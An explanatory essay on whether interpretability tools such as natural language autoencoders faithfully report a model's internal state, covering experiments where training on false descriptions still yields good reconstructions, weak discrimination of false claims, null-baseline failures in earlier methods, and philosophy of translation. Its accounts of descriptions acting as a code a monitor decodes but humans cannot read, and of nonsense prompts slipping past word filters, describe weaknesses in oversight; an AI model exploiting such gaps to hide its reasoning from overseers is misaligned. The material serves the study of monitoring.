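In a natural language autoencoder, a second model must rebuild the activation from the description, a safeguard that the other tools lack. But the verbalizer, which writes the description, starts by imitating another model's guesses about what the target represents. Outside researchers repeated Anthropic's training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed those guesses to see how much they affected the finished tool.

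In one experiment, every guess ended with the same sentence, a call to destroy Carthage. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning then removed it from every description in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the full run. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never varies can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. The verbalizer therefore earned more reward by using the space for something else.

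The researchers next had Claude add a love of Carthage to the guesses, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's trading networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, only two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

Training therefore seems good at removing content that is unrelated to the input. A bias that varies with the text could be much harder to remove. Suppose Claude described the target as suspicious whenever a conversation resembled a test. The word "suspicious" would then help the reconstructor identify those conversations, so training would tend to keep the word even if the target was not suspicious.

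In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. It still quoted the last word correctly, as it almost always did.

The table compares the resulting NLA with one that had a normal warm start. "Plausible" means true of the text, which is not quite the same as true of the activation. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims about 1,000 new texts, with instructions to give partial credit generously.

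| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up with almost the same FVE as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA also became less accurate during training, and its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds. Lek and colleagues saw the same trend in open models, though Anthropic had not seen it in its own models.

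The two NLAs could produce similar descriptions. For example, one text about strength training broke off mid-word at "exer". The normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the one with the false start described a book about exercise. Both descriptions correctly gave "exer" as the text's ending but got most of the details wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true statements may be enough for a good reconstruction. An NLA for this model usually writes three paragraphs, the last about the final token. In earlier work, deleting that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two made little difference. An NLA trained on the final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

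Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. A claim about Portuguese fishing villages is untrue of arpilleras, but it still suggests a traditional craft. It could also be a pattern that people would not notice. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model told to prefer a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference.

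The explanations are compatible but have different consequences for a reader. If only the last paragraph matters, she can ignore the rest. If the false claims also carry information, they are part of a code that the reconstructor can decode but a human reader can't.

In a later, informal experiment, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. The NLA wrote imitations rather than accurate quotations. Given a passage by Aristophanes on learning from one's enemies, it wrote a solemn passage about friendship that ended with nearly the same phrase. Its FVE was 0.67, about as good as an ordinary NLA's. The researcher had not examined the result thoroughly, but it suggests that very different kinds of writing can satisfy the same training objective.

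All these experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 training documents, whereas Anthropic used 100,000 for the same model. The researchers have not tested their results at larger scale, but they say that if the results hold there, they cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

The experiments with false descriptions suggest that an NLA can learn which activation it has received without learning to describe it accurately. Chalnev's tool had already shown signs of this. Its descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they regularly changed the people and objects in a story.

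In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, Kevin Denamganaï separately measured identification, which is matching a description to its activation, and discrimination, which is telling a true description of an activation from a similar false one. An operator needs to do the latter.

Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on real conversations between people and a chatbot, using the NLA's own reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor converted each competing description into an activation, and the description whose activation was closest in direction to the real one won. This setup favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the scoring uses the real activation, which a human reader would never see.

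To test discrimination, Denamganaï had a separate language model rewrite the NLA's descriptions, changing a single claim in each. One description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rewritten version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï also swapped a word mechanically, without trying to make any claim false.

| The NLA's description competed with | Share of comparisons it won |
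|---|---|
| Descriptions of other conversations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9%, depending on the method |

Random choices would win half of the comparisons. The 60.2% is 10.2 percentage points higher, but it comes from only 35 conversations, and its standard error is 6.7 points. The standard error estimates how much the result would typically vary if Denamganaï repeated the test with other conversations. The result is about one and a half standard errors above chance. If the reconstructor could not discriminate at all, a result at least this far from 50% would turn up about one time in eight.

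The draft's 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%, but it also includes rates that would be somewhat useful, so the test does not show that the reconstructor was only guessing. The comparison with mechanical swaps provides some evidence that it could discriminate weakly, because false claims were easier to reject than mechanical changes of similar size. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, though this difference was also barely significant.

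The reconstructor had trouble because a small change in wording produces a small change in the rebuilt activation, whether or not it makes the description false. Activations rebuilt from the original descriptions already pointed about 22 degrees away from the real ones. Making one claim false added an average of 0.06 degrees to that error, while substituting a description of another conversation added about 24 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so by this measure it was worse than the description with a false claim.

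Training does little to improve the NLA here, because the reward depends on how closely a description matches an activation, not on whether it matches better than a similar false description would. Denamganaï suggests adding such comparisons to the training.

### What the discrimination test assumes about truth

Nobody has a list of the claims that are true of an activation, so Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description is true, and that a changed claim is false if its new content does not appear in the conversation.

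The first assumption is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that most claims in the released NLAs' output have no support in the text. If a conversation was about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" would both be wrong, and the reconstructor would have no true description to choose. Such cases would pull the score towards 50%, so the test may underestimate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. But the many false claims in the original descriptions would still be a problem for an operator.

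The second assumption is safer for claims about the conversation, but it does not cover claims about what the target plans or suspects. Those claims matter most for oversight, and the reconstructor might judge them better or worse than claims about the conversation. Denamganaï also did not test a reader who saw only the conversation. Such a reader could presumably tell trademark from copyright without a translation tool.

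The perfect identification score is less impressive than it looks, because each description competed with descriptions of only eight other conversations, and a rough summary is usually enough to tell so few apart. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin, who found that released NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, though this lost roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Descriptions full of details peculiar to one model would probably not have transferred so well.

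### Are themes and larger models more reliable?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes and repeated claims, because even false details usually fit the theme of the text. This makes sense when looking for leads, as they were with the unexpected Russian answers.

Themes are also the easiest thing to guess. A description that correctly identifies a text as Korean history tells the operator nothing she couldn't learn from the text itself. A theme is more informative when it is absent from the text, as when descriptions of an English conversation kept mentioning Russian. The loan application falls in between, because a description that mentions age might reflect the model's reason or just repeat what is on the form.

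Another reply is that larger models confabulate less. Existing figures suggest this. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was right 24% of the time on specific details, where it was weakest, while only 7.6% of all claims from the normal NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were plausible. The Opus NLA did better despite a lower FVE (0.61 compared with 0.70). But the two NLAs also differed in training data and description length, and different models judged their claims. A fair test would train NLAs in the same way for models of several sizes and use one judge to score them all.

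Even if larger translators were clearly more accurate, that would not show whether their claims come from the model's state or from their own guesses. A larger translator has learned more about the world, so its guesses are more often right. When Li and colleagues gave a translator extra knowledge, it produced more correct answers about a target model that had none of that knowledge.

### Tests that the text cannot answer

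Denamganaï argues that giving a monitor the activations as well as the conversation can improve its judgment only on claims that the conversation leaves open. The most informative tests are therefore those in which the text does not contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues' test with fictional people is one example, because the oracle received only a name and had never learned the facts about that person. In their test with secret words, however, the oracle could read the target's hints, so it could have solved part of the puzzle from the text.

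Steering provides an even cleaner test. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment in which researchers steered a model very slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The activation oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing, while a language model given the same writing did not detect it. The oracle must have got the concept from the activations, since the text contained nothing about pirates to paraphrase.

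This is good evidence that a translator can report a model's state, at least when that state is a vector researchers added. Models trained to have hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to read, because that training can shift their activations in a consistent direction. A bank's model that rejects one application because of a missing payslip may show no such shift, so an oracle that can detect a pirate persona might still have to guess why the application was rejected.

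## When have researchers seen meaning that was not there?

Long before activation verbalizers existed, researchers were mistaking chance patterns, features of the input and effects of their own edits for meaning in a network. Often they had chosen examples that fitted an idea, or had not checked what the same method would find in an untrained network. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2023, but researchers have since found similar problems with newer tools.

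### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the scan found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures.

A brain scan divides the brain into many small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If it tests 10,000 voxels and accepts any result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, about 500 voxels will pass even if nothing is happening in the brain. Researchers usually correct for this by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The salmon study left out this correction, and its result contributed to a wider re-examination of statistical methods in neuroscience.

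People could see that the salmon result was wrong without knowing how a salmon's brain works. A null comparison uses the same idea. Researchers apply a method to a system that lacks what they are looking for, and if the method finds it anyway, then finding it elsewhere is only weak evidence that it is there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers replaced everything BERT had learned with random numbers, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for parts of its activations that matched whether a review was positive or negative. They found some when they did not correct for the number of tests. A linear probe trained on the activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. A stricter threshold would probably remove the matches but not the probe's result, because the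 activations of a random network still depend on the words it receives.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. If a network labels a photograph as a junco, a small bird, and the map outlines the bird, a viewer will probably conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps still showed the bird's outline when the network could no longer recognise birds. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, produced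 very similar pictures.

Two other methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM without the "guided" step, passed the test. The plain gradient measures how much the network's score changes when each pixel changes slightly.

Some methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the image. Suppose an image has two black pixels with the value 0, followed by two white pixels with the value 1. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 5 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 5 and −4. If the randomised network's gradients are −1, 6, −3 and 2, the products are 0, 0, −3 and 2. The signs have reversed, but a map that shows only the size of each number highlights the two white pixels in both cases, so the viewer is mostly looking at the image itself.

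Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, yet some maps still highlighted the strokes of a handwritten digit in a way that looked reasonable. If a map of a medical scan looked the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Later work suggests that the test is easier to pass than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a picture with one object, a map of edges will highlight the right object by default, so the original tasks may have made Guided Backpropagation look worse than it is.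 The 2021 paper concludes that the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

Researchers still use the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new method and reports that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether single neurons in BERT stood for concepts. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in an activation. The researchers fed BERT a large set of sentences and read the ones that activated a given neuron most strongly.

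In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". This suggested that the neuron represented song titles. When the researchers ran the same model on sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

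The researchers would not have found the problem using any single dataset, because the sentences within each one were so similar. The neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

To find out how easily people see such patterns, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Others held the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, a mixture of all 768 numbers that nobody had reason to think meaningful. The remaining sets held sentences chosen at random. The annotators did not know which kind of set they were reading.

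| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 20 of 25 sets | 2 | 3 |
| Highest score along a random direction | 27 of 33 sets | 6 | 0 |
| At random | 4 of 29 sets | 11 | 14 |

Random directions seemed meaningful about as often as neurons did, so seeing a pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special role. Annotators saw far fewer patterns in random sentences, which suggests they were not simply imagining them, but at least one annotator still saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Annotators also varied widely, with one recording 0.56 patterns per set of directions examined and another recording 1.6.

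Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The highest-scoring sentences along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. What they share can change from one dataset to another, so a pattern found in one dataset does not show what the direction means.

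Some directions were more consistent. In all four datasets, certain common words, including "can" and "is", became steadily more or less frequent as some neurons' activation increased. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would also help catch wrong labels on sparse autoencoder features.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote a particular next token and taking examples from a mixture of datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text.

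### The supposed vocabulary of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, drew pictures well, but the writing in them was usually gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) suggested that the gibberish was a vocabulary the model had developed.

In "Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2", Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis asked the image generator for a picture of "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and then used the nonsense words in the subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They concluded that the farmers seemed to be talking about birds interfering with their vegetables.

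The original prompt did not mention birds. If the second phrase had produced pictures of rain or tractors, it would have been just as easy to explain why two farmers were discussing them. Because a translation would have seemed to fit whatever the pictures showed, the apparent fit is very weak evidence that the subtitles meant anything.

Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that some of the gibberish gave unrelated images when they typed it back in, and that they had to experiment a lot to find a phrase that worked reliably. Another phrase, which they translated as "bugs" or "pests", produced bugs in only about half of the images, and the rest mostly showed other animals. Even the bird phrase sometimes gave flying insects when they asked for a different artistic style.

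A week later, The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* pointed out that people had hand-picked the published images from many outputs. DALL-E 2 also could not reject nonsense prompts, so any of them would produce some picture. The article suggested that the model might be responding to parts of words, since it splits unfamiliar words into shorter tokens. "Apoploe", for instance, resembles Apodidae, the Latin name for a family of birds.

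Daras and Dimakis had a similar suspicion. DALL-E 2 used another model, CLIP, to convert each prompt into a vector, and they thought the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might lie close to the one for "bird". If so, typing the phrase would reliably produce birds, but this would not show that the phrase meant birds when the model drew it in the subtitles, because drawing letters and processing a prompt are different tasks.

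Neither explanation accounts for all the results. According to The Conversation, deleting single letters from the gibberish seemed to change the images in specific ways. The article also reports that the words did not always combine sensibly, whereas words in a real language should. Daras and Dimakis had, however, obtained some pictures of birds eating bugs by joining two phrases.

A simple control was missing. Researchers could have invented the same number of nonsense phrases, generated images from both groups, and asked people who did not know where each phrase came from to name what the images had in common. If people found a common subject as often for the invented phrases as for the subtitles, there would be no reason to think the subtitles contained a vocabulary. The phrases would still matter for security, because a filter that blocks harmful words might miss nonsense that produces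 the same picture.

### An edit that opened an unused route

Patterns in a model's activations can be coincidences, so researchers often change the activations to find out what the model uses. In one common test, they run the model on two prompts and copy part of the second prompt's activation into the first, often just the component along a single direction. If the answer changes to match the second prompt, they conclude that the direction holds the information the model used to answer.

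*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first varies from prompt to prompt, but later layers ignore it. They use the second, which is always 0. One prompt gives (0, 0) and another gives (2, 0), so neither prompt affects the output through this activation.

Suppose a researcher now copies only the part of the difference that lies along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The full difference between the two prompts' activations is (2, 0), and the part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this part to the first activation gives (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never has in normal use, and the output changes.

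Copying the whole second activation would reveal the mistake, because it gives (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Copying either number alone also leaves the output unchanged. The diagonal edit changes the output only because it uses variation in the number that later layers ignore to switch on the number that normally stays at 0. Deleting the diagonal direction would also mislead, because removing the component along it from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which changes the output too.

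Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model whose task was to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), copying that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the whole output of the same component increased it by 8%.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects like this can still be meaningful. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to control a model, but not for one who wants to know why the model gave its original answer. If an edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use, it adds a cause that was absent from the original run.

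*Whose Effect Is It?* agrees with Makelov and colleagues that the network does not produce such an effect itself, but finds that the direction they had validated as genuine also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation. A larger effect is therefore a warning, not proof that a direction is an illusion. The size of the edit doesn't establish this either, because copying part of the difference between two normal activations never moves the model further than copying all of it.

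The same caution applies to the experiment that changed "spider" to "ant" inside Claude, because the changed answer alone does not show that the model was already using that direction.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders often find features that seem to have clear meanings, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the features reflect what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that had not yet learned anything, and still found features that looked interpretable.

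An untrained network can produce features that people can label, because different words enter it as different vectors. If "Moscow" always enters as the same random vector, later layers will tend to produce recognisable activations for it, and an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active whenever the word appears. Someone could correctly label that feature "Moscow" even though the network contains no information about Moscow, such as the fact that it is a city.

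The paper first appeared as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its current title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), presents the problem as a fault in the scores. These scores typically measure how well a feature's label predicts where else the feature will be active, so the "Moscow" label would score very well. A high score therefore shows that a label fits the feature, but not that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

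Some features are still useful. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features they had found, the model's answer changed. A readable label alone could not have shown that those features affected the answer. A later study by other researchers, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), takes random baselines as its main subject.

### How much does training add?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test for results like these. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then make many random versions of the network, apply the same method to each, and calculate

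p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The researchers used 100 random networks to re-examine three kinds of probe. The first kind used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although those on later layers came closer to doing so. The probes used the average of the activations for all the words in a sentence, and even in a random network that average preserves some trace of whether the words include "awful" or "wonderful".

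The second kind identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Here only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers still contained the information, but much of it was already present in the vectors for individual words.

For the third, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They scored the predictions with R², which has the same scale as FVE. The vectors for the names scored about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38, while the trained model's later layers scored clearly higher. The trained layers therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

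A comparison measures the contribution of whatever it removes. The place-name test randomised the layers but kept the learned word vectors, so it measured what the layers contributed. Li and colleagues used a text-only model, which had no access to the activations, to measure what a translation tool adds beyond what can be learned from the text alone.

An explanation that fits a trained network but not a random one may still not be the right one. Suppose a network copies its input, either 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone gives the right output every time, and might conclude that A produces the output. Another who switches off A could conclude the same about B. Both explanations are incomplete, even though neither would fit a random network.

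More interventions can settle this case. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based only on B does not predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based only on A. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which components can replace one another. The paper argues that this problem is deeper than the one in the salmon study, because correcting for the number of tests does not help.

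*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites two 2026 studies that found a related mistake in work on models that reason in vectors. Researchers had explained these models' answers by interpreting their intermediate vectors, but the vectors often did not cause the answers.

The paper points out that many of the fixes so far have been statistical, including limits on how complex a probe can be and comparisons with random networks. This counts against the idea that better tools will solve these problems without new statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest ideas for later testing. Anthropic's engineers used translations this way when they traced the unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. But if a company discounts a safety test because a translation suggests that the model suspected it was being tested, the company is treating an untested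 idea as a finding.

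## What would make a translation of a machine's state correct?

A translation can be wrong only if there is some standard for a correct one. Some philosophers doubt that speakers' behaviour is enough to single out one correct translation of an unknown human language. Researchers who study an AI system have more evidence, because they can inspect and change its internal states. But they have no settled theory of when such a state counts as a belief or a goal, and no list of the model's beliefs to check a translation against.

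### Quine's linguist

In 1960, the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that no outsider had translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test the guess, she asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether people agree. At first she has to guess which of their words means "yes". Quine suggests that she repeat people's own statements back to them, since they will probably agree with those.

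Suppose people agree to "Gavagai?" exactly when a rabbit is in view. Their answers fit "rabbit", "attached rabbit parts" and "a brief stage in a rabbit's life" equally well, because wherever one is present, so are the others. Pointing at the animal does not help, for the same reason. A linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, which ought to rule out brief stages, but first she has to translate "the same". If the phrase she uses means "a stage of the same animal", the answer "yes" fits the stages too.

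Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers say, or would say, and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He thought that, beyond a certain point, no fact makes one manual right and the other wrong, so more evidence would not help the linguist choose. Sentences closely tied to what people are perceiving leave the least room for disagreement.

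The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes two claims about translation. The first is that manuals can disagree about what a word refers to but agree on the import of the whole sentence, as in the rabbit case. Quine thought this was easy to prove. The second, bolder claim is that equally good manuals could differ on the import of whole sentences. Quine had no realistic example of this and later called it a "conjecture". It may be wrong, because a translation must also preserve the links between sentences, such as which ones people accept because they accept others, and perhaps no two rival manuals could both do that. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy*, Edward Becker tries in his book to refute the indeterminacy of translation using only premises that a follower of Quine could accept.

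An operator needs to worry only about the bolder claim, because it matters a great deal whether a database agent represents that a backup exists or that one should exist. Whether the agent represents a backup or the attached parts of one makes no difference.

### The risk in a charitable reading

*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, describes a circular problem faced by Davidson, a student of Quine's. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what a sentence means, but needs the sentence's meaning to work out the belief. GPT-5's use of "Redwood" raises this problem because whether the model was wrong about who was testing it depends on what the word means.

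Davidson broke the circle with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right and works out meanings from there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, the assumption that a speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent, and correspondence, the assumption that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. Charity favours reading "Redwood" as a general term for a safety test, since that makes GPT-5 right. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) takes Davidson's lesson to be that charity is not optional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* points out that rival interpretations remain even with charity.

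As Lepore explains in *Conceptual schemes* (1998), Davidson's method leads any successful interpreter to conclude that a speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. This is risky with a machine, because someone who assumes that a system reasons as she would will find a humanlike reasoner, whatever the system is doing. For example, a charitable interpreter would explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition by saying that the model carried the 1, although it did not.

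Quine noticed that his linguist makes the same assumption when she chooses "rabbit" over "rabbit stage". She assumes the speakers are enough like her to have a short word for whole rabbits. This assumption is safer for people than for machines. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that psychological principles that hold for people may not hold for an AI system. He makes an exception for the principle that a system acts in ways it believes will bring about what it wants, because this is part of what "believe" and "want" mean.

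### Matching what a listener would believe

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a criterion that does not assume machines and people would say the same thing in the same situation. They trained pairs of software agents to cooperate by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers, a language they called "neuralese". In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether the agents are sending their exact positions or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection.

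Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so the researchers had no translated examples to learn from. They proposed that a vector and an English phrase have the same meaning if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a vector z and a phrase z′, they measure the mismatch as

q(z, z′) = average over contexts of Σ β(x | z) · ln [ β(x | z) / β(x | z′) ]

Here β(x | z) is the probability that a listener should assign to situation x after receiving z, given what the listener can already see. The average covers the contexts in which speakers are likely to use the two messages. The sum is a KL divergence, so q is zero when both messages lead to identical beliefs. The best translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest q.

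Suppose the other car is equally likely to be entering the intersection or waiting. Its agent sends a particular vector 40% of the time when entering and 10% of the time when waiting. A listener who receives the vector should therefore give "entering" a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and "waiting" a probability of 0.2. The table compares three phrases people might use.

| Phrase | How often people use it when entering | How often when waiting | Beliefs it implies (entering, waiting) | KL divergence from (0.8, 0.2) |
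|---|---|---|---|---|
| "going through" | 30% | 10% | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.007 |
| "ok" | 50% | 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.19 |
| "waiting here" | 2% | 18% | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.36 |

"Going through" is the best translation. A system that matched on usage would choose "ok", the phrase people say most often in the situations where the agent sends the vector. But people say "ok" equally often in both situations, so it is useless as a translation.

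Andreas and colleagues also decided against choosing translations by what the listener does. In a version of their example, the possible shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, and the listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small". One language has a name for each shape, but the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but the listener then can't tell whether the shape is the large hexagon or the small octagon. "Few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, but makes them falsely believe the shape is a triangle.

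The natural language autoencoder that began with false descriptions had much the same fault. Its text worked well for the reconstructor but would have misled a person, so it is a bad translation by the belief criterion.

Matching beliefs also limits how much performance can suffer. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, Andreas and colleagues prove that if q is at most D, relying on the translation lowers expected reward by at most √(2D). The proof assumes a listener who always takes the best action given her beliefs. For D = 0.007, the bound is about 0.12. For D = 1.36, it is 1.65, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

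The researchers tested the method on a game about colours, a game about photographs of birds, and the driving game, for which they recorded pairs of people playing nearly 400 games. A listener received a translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker had been in. The researchers used a simple model to stand in for English speakers, and it agreed with real people's choices 77% to 83% of the time. Belief matching was the most accurate method in all three games. With colours, the simulated listener did slightly better on the agents' translated messages than on people's own, which suggests the agents had found a better way of describing colours.

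The driving game was much harder.

| Translation | Random choice of message | Matching on usage | Matching on beliefs | Speaker and listener share a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralese into English | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| English into neuralese | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

An operator could learn very little from the translations, since accuracy was 57% and guessing would give 50%. The criterion may be sound, but it only ranks the phrases available. The method returns the nearest phrase even if people never said anything close to what the agent's vector conveys.

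Applying the formula also requires knowing which situations the speaker might be in and how often the speaker would send each message in each one. A driving game has a manageable set of situations, but a language model's activation could concern almost anything. The beliefs in the formula are the listener's beliefs about the speaker's situation, and they leave out what the speaker wants.

### Beliefs and goals

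Chalmers argues that an adequate interpretation has to identify a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the orders table has a backup". An attitude is a way of relating to that claim. The system might believe the claim, want it to be true, or suppose it is true to work out what would follow.

Many interpretability tools find only concepts. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A correct translation needs the full proposition and the system's attitude toward it. A system that believes banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

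No theory fully explains what gives an internal state its content, but most rely on two ideas, which Chalmers calls information and use. A state represents cats according to the information idea if it reliably occurs when cats are present, and according to the use idea if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Chalmers reports that few philosophers now think either idea is enough on its own.

A network trained to play the board game Othello meets both conditions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes that could read from its activations whether, for example, a black tile was on square e4, so the activations carried that information. When they altered the activations to represent a white tile there, the network made moves that fit the changed board, which showed that it used the information.

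In another experiment, researchers edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would easily make that connection, so calling the result a belief overstates it. Chalmers similarly argues that a model whose answers change with the wording of a question may have no stable belief on the matter.

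Goals are harder to establish than beliefs about a game board. Researchers can label a probe's training examples by looking at the board, but they have no independent record of what a system wants. They can infer a goal from actions only by assuming something about beliefs, the same circle Davidson described for meanings. An agent that deletes the orders table might want to save space and believe that a backup exists, or it might want to destroy the records and believe that there is no backup.

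Chalmers proposes a "thought log" as a long-term aim, which would list a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, an entry might give the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win, and a probability of 0.8 for that judgement. A log based on activations would cover only the attitudes active at the time. It would omit beliefs that are stored in the weights but not currently in use, which are like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

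### Why there is no answer key

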